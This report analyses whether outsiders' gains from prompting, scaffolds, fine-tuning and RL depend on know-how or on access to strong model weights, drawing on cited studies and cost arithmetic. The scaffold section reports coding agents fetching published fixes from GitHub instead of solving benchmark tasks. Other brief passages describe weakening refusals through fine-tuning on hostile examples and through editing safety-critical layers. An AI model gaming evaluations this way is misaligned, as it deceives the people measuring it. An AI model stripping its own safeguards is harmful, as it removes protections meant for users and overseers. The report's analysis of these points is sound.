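# How far cheap AI enhancements depend on access to a strong base model

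## What has to be judged: know-how or access to a strong model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or other output after training on a very large collection of examples. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and agents that write software or operate a computer for a user. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment on which more than 100 experts advised. Improving a finished model can cost a tiny fraction of that. To judge what a university group, a start-up or a criminal gang could do with AI, one therefore has to find out whether it lacks the know-how to improve a model or access to a strong model to improve.

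### How a language model is made and improved

Pretraining is the costly part. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and after wrong predictions an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that later predictions are slightly better. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text but is clumsy at following instructions. Its weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file can run, copy and change the model.

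An enhancement is any method that makes a model perform better after pretraining, from a better-worded request to months of further training. Outsiders can enhance only models they can access. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, usually without the training data and code. The American start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, this way in July 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out.

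The alternative is an API, through which customers send inputs and receive outputs while the provider keeps the weights. A black-box API offers only this, while a fine-tuning API also trains the provider's model on the customer's data. OpenAI has long run a fine-tuning API but is winding it down. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Thinking Machines sells a comparable service, Tinker, for open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*, training jobs from many customers share the company's own machines.

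Fine-tuning itself means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, say a hospital's X-ray images. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the weights frozen and trains a small add-on. Take one layer of the model, a table W of d × k weights. LoRA learns two narrow tables, A with d × r numbers and B with r × k, and adds their product:

W′ = W + AB

With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, the layer has about 16.8 million weights and the add-on has 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 weights. For a whole model with billions of weights, the add-on typically has millions of numbers, though *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes a variant that can shrink it to a single number. The add-on is useless alone because it steers abilities that the frozen weights already hold. This is why the method is cheap and why it needs a capable base model.

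In reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, the model tries tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards what scored well. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Thinking Machines used a form of it for its model Inkling, whose last training phase drew on data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

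*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes a scaffold as software around the model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call, how its actions take effect and when the run ends. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, are scaffolds in this sense. A scaffold does not change the model's weights.

### A test for the binding constraint

An actor's binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise the actor's results while more of the other inputs would not. Two swaps bring it to light. Give the actor the best available recipe, meaning the whole method of prompts, scaffold and training procedure, and keep the model fixed. Then go back to the start, give the actor a better model and keep the old recipe. If S(m, r) is the score with model m and recipe r, and the actor starts from m₀ and r₀, the comparison is between

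- the gain from know-how, S(m₀, r₁) − S(m₀, r₀), and
- the gain from the model, S(m₁, r₀) − S(m₀, r₀).

The larger gain points to the constraint. Some invented success rates, in per cent, show how the answer can change.

| Actor and task | Now | Best recipe, same model | Better model, same recipe | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, sorting letters by subject | 60 | 90 | 68 | Know-how |
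| Hobbyist, repairing faults in a large program | 5 | 8 | 35 | Model |
| Company, repairing the same faults | 35 | 55 | 40 | Know-how |

The hobbyist lacks know-how for the letters and a strong model for the repairs. The company does the same repairs but already runs the strong model, so it lacks the recipe. The repairs also show that the recipe and the strong model can increase each other's effect. The best recipe adds 3 points on the weak model and 20 on the strong one. A hobbyist who got both would go from 5 to 55, a gain of 50 points, whereas the separate gains add up to 33.

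Sometimes neither swap helps. Suppose the hobbyist gets a better model, but its weights are too large for any machine the hobbyist owns. The score stays at 5 because the hobbyist lacks computing power. A lack of data can limit the score in the same way.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes a small, real case from wildlife monitoring. Fergus took DeepFaune, an open French model that names animals in camera-trap photographs, and fine-tuned it on 28 British classes. On species-level labels, the fine-tuned model was right for 88.8% of images, against 56.5% and 59.0% for two general models. Fine-tuning made most of that difference, because DeepFaune has one label for all squirrels and British conservationists must tell red from grey. On DeepFaune's own coarser labels, the newest version of DeepFaune scored 91.4% and the British model still scored 88.8%. When Fergus applied the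 same recipe to the newer DeepFaune classifier, with no new data, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.8. Training on a tenth of the images gave similar accuracy, took about 22 minutes and used under 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

So within one project, the recipe determined the fine distinctions, while the starting model mattered most for the coarse ones. The starting model's effect is small, though. The three DeepFaune-based models did not differ significantly on a stricter subset of 1,850 images from contributors whose pictures did not overlap with the training archive.

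Studies of language-model agents also differ on whether the model or the scaffold matters more. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. The choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, and the fit between the two for another 12%; the rest was variation from run to run. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that the scaffold mattered somewhat more among public entries on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. Changing the scaffold under one model moved the score by a median of 15.6 percentage points, and changing the model under one scaffold moved it by 12.0. The medical comparison is more trustworthy because it held everything else fixed, whereas leaderboard teams tune scaffold and model together.

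Both figures also depend on which models and scaffolds are compared. If three models are of similar strength, the choice of model will seem to matter little. The comparison should therefore swap in a recipe and a model that the actor in question might really get. The results also depend on what is measured. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open models in three scaffolds, the scaffold had almost no effect on whether a task succeeded. But one model, Kimi K3, used half as many tokens (the units of text for which users pay) per solved task in one scaffold as in another, so know-how can still help an actor short of money.

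### Two opposed views

On one view, enhancement know-how spreads freely, so whoever controls strong weights controls how capability spreads. One argument for this view is that enhancements are cheap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) surveyed tools, prompting, scaffolds, selection among many answers and better fine-tuning data. The one-time cost was below 10% of pretraining in every case and often below 0.1%, for gains that would otherwise have taken several times the training compute. Another argument is that the methods become public. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out the advance and copy it. The newsletter Interconnects traces post-training recipes from InstructGPT in 2022 to MiMo Flash V2 in 2026, including open recipes from 2024 such as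 Tülu 3's. Students can even practice pretraining at toy scale: NVIDIA publishes instructions for nanochat, researcher Andrej Karpathy's teaching program, which goes from raw text to a working chatbot for about $100.

If recipes are public and pretraining costs hundreds of millions, strong weights are the scarce input, and a developer who does not release them keeps control over their use. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards or withdraw the model. The host can do none of this to a downloaded copy.

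The weak point is the claim that know-how spreads "freely". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) favours securing weights and limiting open releases, but it also calls for protecting algorithmic secrets, which would be pointless if no secret could be kept. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less computing power than the leaders, evidently still need trial and error despite copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that they spend much more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

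The opposite view holds that strong weights are already abundant, so the limiting factors are skill, data and computing power. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* argues that open-weight models have reached the level that made closed models far more useful in November 2025, and that no ban can now recall them. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes this constraint in a mathematical model of release policy, as a delay between the release of the weights and the day a given group can use them effectively. The delay can differ between groups, so a release that helps a large company at once may help a small one much later or not at all.

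Epoch AI puts the most weight on computing power. It calls this the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that clever methods can make up for a tenfold shortage. That claim is about frontier models and has little bearing on a squirrel classifier. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of the start-up Prime Intellect put more weight on expertise, urging companies to post-train models on what their own staff know. Prime Intellect sells tools for this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but downloading a model's weights doesn't provide specialist knowledge.

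Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what an actor needs with what it lacks. People who emphasize access to a strong base model are considering what would happen if that access ended, while people who emphasize know-how are describing current conditions, in which models are available and know-how is more often missing. Both can be right, because a base model may be necessary for every enhancement and still not be the binding constraint, as long as others keep giving good ones away.

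It is not settled whether large organisations will keep releasing model weights. Fergus concludes that small teams depend on these releases, under licences that can change. RedMonk notes that Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than K2, and that Meta followed its open Llama models with a closed one, Muse Spark. How much access matters also depends on the task. The best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by some months, which could ruin a company competing at the frontier but would make no noticeable difference to someone sorting letters.

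### Three actors and the order of the steps

Whether a cost is affordable depends on the budget, so this report considers three actors. The poorest is a hobbyist with one consumer gaming graphics card. Such a card can run only small models, but these improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models of this size match frontier performance within a year. The largest open models are far too big for the card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at four bits each would fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly sixty times the memory of a 24-gigabyte card.

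If a leading system costs $200 million, the low end of "hundreds of millions", a team with $1 million has only 0.5% of what it would need to build a rival. By the 2023 estimates, an enhancement for such a system would cost from less than $200,000 to $20 million. The team could pay for the cheaper enhancements if someone else supplied the model.

The third is a mid-resourced actor, a company that spends about $150 million a year on computing. That is much more than the other two spend but much less than the leaders do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends the smaller company's annual computing budget about every day and a half. Still, $150 million is enough to make pretraining its own base model a serious option, though not a frontier one, so this actor may be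 able to overcome a lack of access to other people's weights.

For any of these actors, the judgement proceeds in this order:

1. Sort the enhancements by the access they need, since some work through any API and others require the weights.
2. Measure how much of the result comes from the base model, and find out whether post-training adds ability or draws out what pretraining put there.
3. Look at what people did when strong weights became public, through the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion and through the leaks of NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu.
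4. Check whether the actor can run the weights.
5. Price the enhancement, then the alternative of pretraining a base model.
6. Check whether a stronger model's outputs can stand in for its weights.
7. Estimate what a halt in open-weight releases would do.
8. Decide where control over diffusion can act.

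## Sort the enhancements by the access they need

An actor without a model's weights can still improve what the model does, but how much depends on the access the provider grants. There are five common levels of access. The lowest is the black-box API, which takes in text and returns text. At the second level, the API also returns token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each next word or piece of a word was. The third is the fine-tuning API. The fourth is hosted training, in which a company trains an open-weight model on its own machines, often with the customer deciding the details. The fullest access is the weights file itself, on hardware the actor owns or rents.

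The table lists each enhancement at the lowest level that suffices.

| Access | Enhancements that become possible | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Prompting, automatic prompt optimisation, retrieval, tools, scaffolds, sampling with voting or a checker | Price, logging, refusals, hidden reasoning, withdrawal of the model |
| Text plus token probabilities | Exact confidence scores, ranking of fixed answers | The same, and whether to return probabilities at all |
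| Fine-tuning API | Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, RL with the customer's grader | The same, and which models, methods and amounts of data to allow |
| Hosted training on open weights | Fine-tuning and RL with the customer's own training procedure | Price, logging, list of models |
| Downloaded file | Continued pretraining, full-parameter RL, merging, quantization, editing of internals | Licence terms |

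Retrieval, voting and checking all work without access to the model's weights. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Voting picks the most common of several sampled answers. A checker, such as a set of software tests, picks an answer that works. If a model solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts, then with five attempts and a perfect checker it solves the problem with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The simplest form of distillation also works through a black-box API.

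### What an API customer depends on

Providers of reasoning models control price, logging and refusals, and they often hide the intermediate steps or show only a summary, which makes wrong answers harder for customers to diagnose. The provider can also withdraw the model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, but it reserves the right to act sooner for safety or compliance reasons. The original GPT-5 of August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, and customers who tuned their prompts for it have to test them again on a successor.

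### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

How far can prompts alone go? Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared a program that rewrites prompts with reinforcement learning that changes weights. Both try to maximise the same quantity, the expected score

E[ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ)) ]

where Φ is the AI system, x a task, μ the scoring rule, Π the prompts and Θ the weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts Θ. GEPA leaves Θ alone and adjusts Π, so it also works on a model whose weights the provider never releases. It runs in a loop:

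1. Take a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training tasks.
2. Show a language model the prompt, the record of each run, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and ask for a better prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score rises, add the prompt to the pool and score it on a larger validation set.
4. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

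GEPA first draws a prompt to build on from all those that do best on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on many. Across four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always built on the best prompt so far.

One of the starting prompts told the model only to produce a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA turned this into a page of instructions. One instruction is to search for the wider region when the question asks about it but the summary describes a small parish.

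Agrawal and colleagues ran the comparison on Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. Their RL method was GRPO, a common one that samples a group of answers and rewards those that score above the group's average. They also ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model available to them only through OpenAI's API. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B with RL | Qwen3 8B with GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini with GEPA |
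|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| Checking claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| Delegating without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
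| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

RL used 24,000 attempts on each task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. The result is strong evidence that black-box methods can achieve a lot, but weaker evidence that they beat RL in general. RL moved the HotpotQA score by only one point, so a better RL recipe might have done more, and the direct comparison covers only one small model. RL did win on AIME, plausibly because instructions help less when the model already understands the task but struggles with the calculation. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so RL's six-point lead is a difference of about two problems.

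The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also worked on another model. Unedited, they raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A customer whose model is shut down can probably reuse much of this kind of work with a new one.

### Swapping the scaffold under a fixed model

Scaffolds also work through a black-box API, and estimates of what they add vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects some large effects from changing the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, while six leading models under the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, an automated search for a better scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7%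 to 77.0%.

Many figures like these come from a single run, but an agent's score varies between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026) measured that variation in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and then repeating runs unchanged. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add file tools, long instructions and automatic shortening of the history. The agents had no internet access because, in early trials that allowed it, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs fetched the published fix from GitHub.

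No scaffold led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same scaffold. On a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

Some pairings of model and scaffold did affect scores. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower on the larger set in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode does not continue a reply that hits the output limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better in OpenCode, solving 27 of the 45 hard tasks both times, compared with 20 and 21 in mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar exception, in which the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two.

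In Liu and Han's data, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. The weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 10 to 15 of the 45 hard tasks depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38. Vendors' own scaffolds also didn't help in *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 tasks on the software that runs AI models for customers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% in Codex and Opus 5 solved 69.8% in Claude Code.

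These results conflict less than they seem to with Zhang and colleagues' claim, which covers only long tasks and models of comparable strength. A Qwen model with 35 billion weights is not comparable in strength to Opus 5.5. Liu and Han also tested three well-built scaffolds, and a badly fitted one can ruin a score. In an earlier study they cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An actor with a poor scaffold therefore lacks know-how, but can fix most of that by downloading mini-SWE-agent or OpenCode, which are free. After that, switching to a much stronger model is likely to help more than trying more scaffolds.

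### Token probabilities

Token probabilities help most when the answer comes from a fixed list. A hobbyist sorting letters might see that the model gave "complaint" 55% and "invoice" 40%, and set that letter aside for a person to read. Without access to the probabilities, the hobbyist can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. For a true probability p and n answers, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 5 percentage points when p is 55% and n is 100.

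For estimating a model's confidence, access to its probabilities mainly saves money. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a team that estimated closed models' confidence from prompts and repeated samples. The team's method did not do significantly worse than methods with full access to the model.

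### Fine-tuning APIs in late 2026

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes an RL service in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader (a rule or program that scores answers), and OpenAI runs the training on its own machines.

In June 2025, according to Miller and colleagues, OpenAI's fine-tuning API let customers choose among supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL with a grader. Customers could set three training parameters and monitor a few measures of progress. The upload limit was 512 megabytes, half what it had been, though customers could ask for more. At roughly four bytes per token, 512 megabytes is about 130 million tokens, far more than many projects need. Miller and colleagues also describe a study in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through this API on a handful of hostile examples weakened its refusals.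 A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore gives up some control over what the model will refuse.

Little of this service remains. Users in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* reported in May 2026 that supervised fine-tuning covered only variants of GPT-4.1, and RL only the small reasoning model o4-mini. Microsoft (2026) was also selling RL on o4-mini through its Azure cloud in April. But OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026, which appears to leave its own RL service without a model. It set the same date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

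OpenAI recommends that customers with fine-tuned versions of these models switch to newer base models, which don't carry over the old fine-tuning. Customers can run their other fine-tuned models as long as OpenAI keeps the underlying model, but they cannot move the tuned weights to another company.

### Hosted training on open weights

Hosted services now offer more control over training than OpenAI's API did, though on different models. With Tinker, the customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines Lab's servers do the heavy computation. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four functions that connect the program to the servers. *Sample* generates text from the model. *Forward_backward* takes the customer's data and loss function (the formula that measures how wrong an output is) and computes which way each trainable number should move.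 *Optim_step* then moves the numbers, and *save_state* stores the result.

An RL run calls these functions in a loop. The customer's program samples answers, scores them by any rule the customer chooses, sends the scores back as part of the loss and requests an update. OpenAI's service ran the loop itself and let the customer supply only the grader.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation states that Tinker trains LoRA add-ons and offers no full fine-tuning. Customers can download what they have trained. The models range from 4 billion to a trillion weights, so a hobbyist whose graphics card can hold only a small model can fine-tune a much larger one. Training can also be cheap. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, puts training on Qwen3 8B at $0.44 per million tokens from July 2026, so ten million tokens would cost $4.40. Huynh, who writes for the cloud company Beam, adds that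 for small models this is two to four times the cost of renting the hardware directly.

The host still sets the price, chooses the models and handles the customer's data, although Thinking Machines Lab promises not to train on that data. The host has less power over customers than OpenAI does because other companies can host the same open weights. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning for models from 1.5 billion weights up to OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models, runs a LoRA training service that accepts programs written for Tinker. Large customers use such services too. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, worked with Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted RL platform, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison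 (2026).

A developer can offer hosted training without openly releasing the model. On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered a new model for fine-tuning while its weights were still closed (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Customers could download their trained add-ons only once the company released the weights, which it planned to do the following week, after outside safety tests. The delay was deliberate, and the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes monitored API access and hosted fine-tuning as stages before a release. A developer could stop at the second stage and still let customers train its model in depth.

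### What only the file allows

Some methods operate on the whole set of weights, and the services above do not offer them. Model merging is the simplest to describe. If two models have the same layout and descend from the same base model, an actor can average them, weight by weight:

W = (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂

α sets the share of the second model. The average can combine some of what each model has learned, and computing it requires no training. Miller and colleagues describe a team that merged a general model with one trained for biology and added some supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model scored about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical benchmarks.

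Continued pretraining, which trains a model on large amounts of new general text, needs the weights file because it usually updates most or all of the weights and exceeds the data limits of a fine-tuning API. Quantization also needs the file because it stores the weights with fewer bits. Editing a model's internals requires the same access. Researchers in Singapore located layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that are critical to safety and edited them to make the models resist attempts to get around refusals. Someone else with access to the weights could edit those layers to make refusals easier to get around.

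Miller and colleagues also counted how often research needs a model's weights, using about 550 papers that mention one of eight open model families, such as Llama 2 or Mistral, in the title or abstract. In 258 of them, researchers used the model in a way that required its weights. That is nearly half the sample, but the share doesn't carry over to all work with open models, because many of the other papers only mentioned a model and the sample favours highly cited research. The breakdown of the 258 is more informative, though some papers count more than once.

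| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination of internals | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression, including quantization | 27% | Always |
| Other modification | 16% | Always |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Always |
| Combination, including merging | 8% | Always |
| Hardware tests | 1% | Always |

Prompting, the eighth use in Miller and colleagues' classification, never needs the weights. In the closed-model papers they reviewed for comparison, researchers almost only prompted the models. Miller and colleagues had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight.

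An actor does not always need the weights to fine-tune a model, though people often assume so and the 67% seems to support them. Miller and colleagues judged each paper against OpenAI's API and found that it would not have supported most of the fine-tuning, because the researchers used their own techniques or too much data. They classed preference tuning as needing weights because OpenAI did not yet offer it when the papers appeared.

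Their papers date from 2019 to 2024, before Tinker opened. One team in the sample, from the University of Virginia and Princeton, devised a simpler reward function for aligning models, which OpenAI's API could not run. Tinker lets customers write their own loss function, so it could probably run the team's method today. Such a team would not need to hold the model file, but it would still need Meta, Alibaba or another developer to have made a good model available to the host.

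### A stronger model or deeper methods

Most actors must choose between a stronger closed model that they can change only shallowly through an API and a weaker open-weight model that they can change more deeply. Suppose the closed model scores C and gains a from black-box methods, while the open model scores O and gains d from deeper ones. The open model is the better choice if O + d > C + a, which means the extra gain from deeper methods (d − a) must be larger than the initial gap between the two models (C − O).

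In the GEPA experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini started 7.8 points ahead of Qwen3 8B and gained another 12.2 from better prompts. Methods that need deeper access would have had to add more than 20 points to Qwen to overtake it, but RL added only 3.7. Even without any optimisation, GPT-4.1 Mini had a higher average than the RL-trained Qwen.

Larger gains do occur on narrow tasks. Thinking Machines Lab reports that supervised fine-tuning raised the tool-use accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 42.9% to 63.2%. A newer method from MIT, in which expert demonstrations guide the model's learning from its own answers, raised it to 70.6%. Miller and colleagues describe work at Ohio State University in which one of the open models fine-tuned on chemistry data surpassed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Thinking Machines says its customers have beaten frontier models at tasks including financial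 judgment and hardware design, but it sells the service they used, and customers who failed have little reason to publish their results.

On harder general work, the closed model's lead can be hard to overcome, even with methods that need deeper access. In Thinking Machines Lab's test of graphics-chip programming, GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 63 of 69 tasks, while the company's own Inkling 2 Small solved 54.25. Fine-tuning would have to help Inkling 2 Small solve almost nine more tasks just to match the unmodified GPT-6 Astra.

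The same choice arises in forecasting. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines Lab by the forecasting firm Mantic, reports that the most successful entries in forecasting tournaments have combined an off-the-shelf model, such as Gemini 3 or GPT-5, with software that gathers relevant information. Mantic used Tinker to test whether a model fine-tuned for forecasting could replace the off-the-shelf one. It kept the information-gathering software, which works with either model.

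## Measure how much of the result comes from the base model

Mantic changed only the model, so a difference in forecasting must come from the model. But it's hard to compare such results across tasks, because ten points on a forecasting score mean something different from ten points on a mathematics test. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, compute-equivalent gain, in Epoch AI's December 2023 survey of enhancements. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a score as much as the enhancement does. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

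### Compute-equivalent gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach that higher score.
4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

Sometimes a comparison of two published models shows an enhancement's gain directly. In one experiment on mathematics word problems, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 answers to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the most promising one. This combination beat a version with 175 billion weights that had no verifier. The larger version took about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier improved results at least as much as increasing training compute by that factor.

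Davidson and colleagues interpolate when no such pair exists. In a later experiment, about 200 times more pretraining compute raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%. Training the verifier on each step of a solution, instead of only on the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, those 8 points equal the gain from multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

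The table gives one example of each type of enhancement in the survey.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, which learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
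| Scaffolds | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programs | None | 80 times |
| Choice among answers | Verifier with 100 answers | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning data | Orca, which learned from explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

According to Epoch AI's summary of the survey, some enhancements improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at under 1% of the cost. That percentage excludes human labour and the cost of running the model, which matters to a small team if every answer costs 200 times as much. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves but relied on papers that introduced the enhancements, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well.

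A 2025 update, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, applies the measure to RL post-training for reasoning. It fits a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and uses it to estimate how much pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the estimate is about 9 times as much as it had. Estimates across several models and tests range from 1 to 100 times, centred near 10. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of the gain came from letting the model think longer, which costs money at every use.

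### What a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose a small company has a base model trained with 10²³ FLOP, and a rival has one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company finds an enhancement with a gain of 10. Multiplying each model's training compute by its gain gives the training compute of an unenhanced model with the same performance.

| Who uses the enhancement | Company | Rival | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
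| Nobody | 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 400 times |
| Only the company | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40 times |
| Both | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 400 times |

The enhancement narrows the gap with a rival only until the rival copies it. Epoch AI makes the same point about Chinese laboratories, arguing that a tenfold gap stays the same size if an enhancement helps everyone equally.

If the company combined two independent tenfold enhancements, the gains would multiply to 100 and leave an unenhanced rival 4 times ahead. In practice, gains overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured improvements to pretraining one at a time and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9. If two tenfold enhancements overlapped to the same degree, they would give about 22 instead of 100, and the rival would still be 18 times ahead. Nobody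 has measured this overlap well for methods applied after pretraining, though Davidson and colleagues also expected diminishing returns.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Most methods don't have a single gain, such as 10, because the gain depends on the task. Toolformer got no better at translation, even though its tools included a translator. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method for training models to follow instructions, has an estimated gain of over 3,900 on that task and none on many other language benchmarks. Epoch AI found that reasoning training brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, including one for identifying where a photograph was taken.

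A huge estimated gain can also mean that pretraining does little to raise the score. Google's Minerva, a model fine-tuned on cleaned-up scientific text, has an estimated gain of 5 on easy word problems and 1,700 on harder competition problems. Scores on the harder problems rose so slowly with pretraining that, by the formula, matching the fine-tuned model would take an unrealistic amount of compute. Epoch AI itself calls some of these estimates implausible.

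The estimate also depends on which models are compared. The figure of 9 for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. This made extra compute look less useful and chain of thought look more useful. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic's models, on mostly less mathematical tasks, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the measure was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

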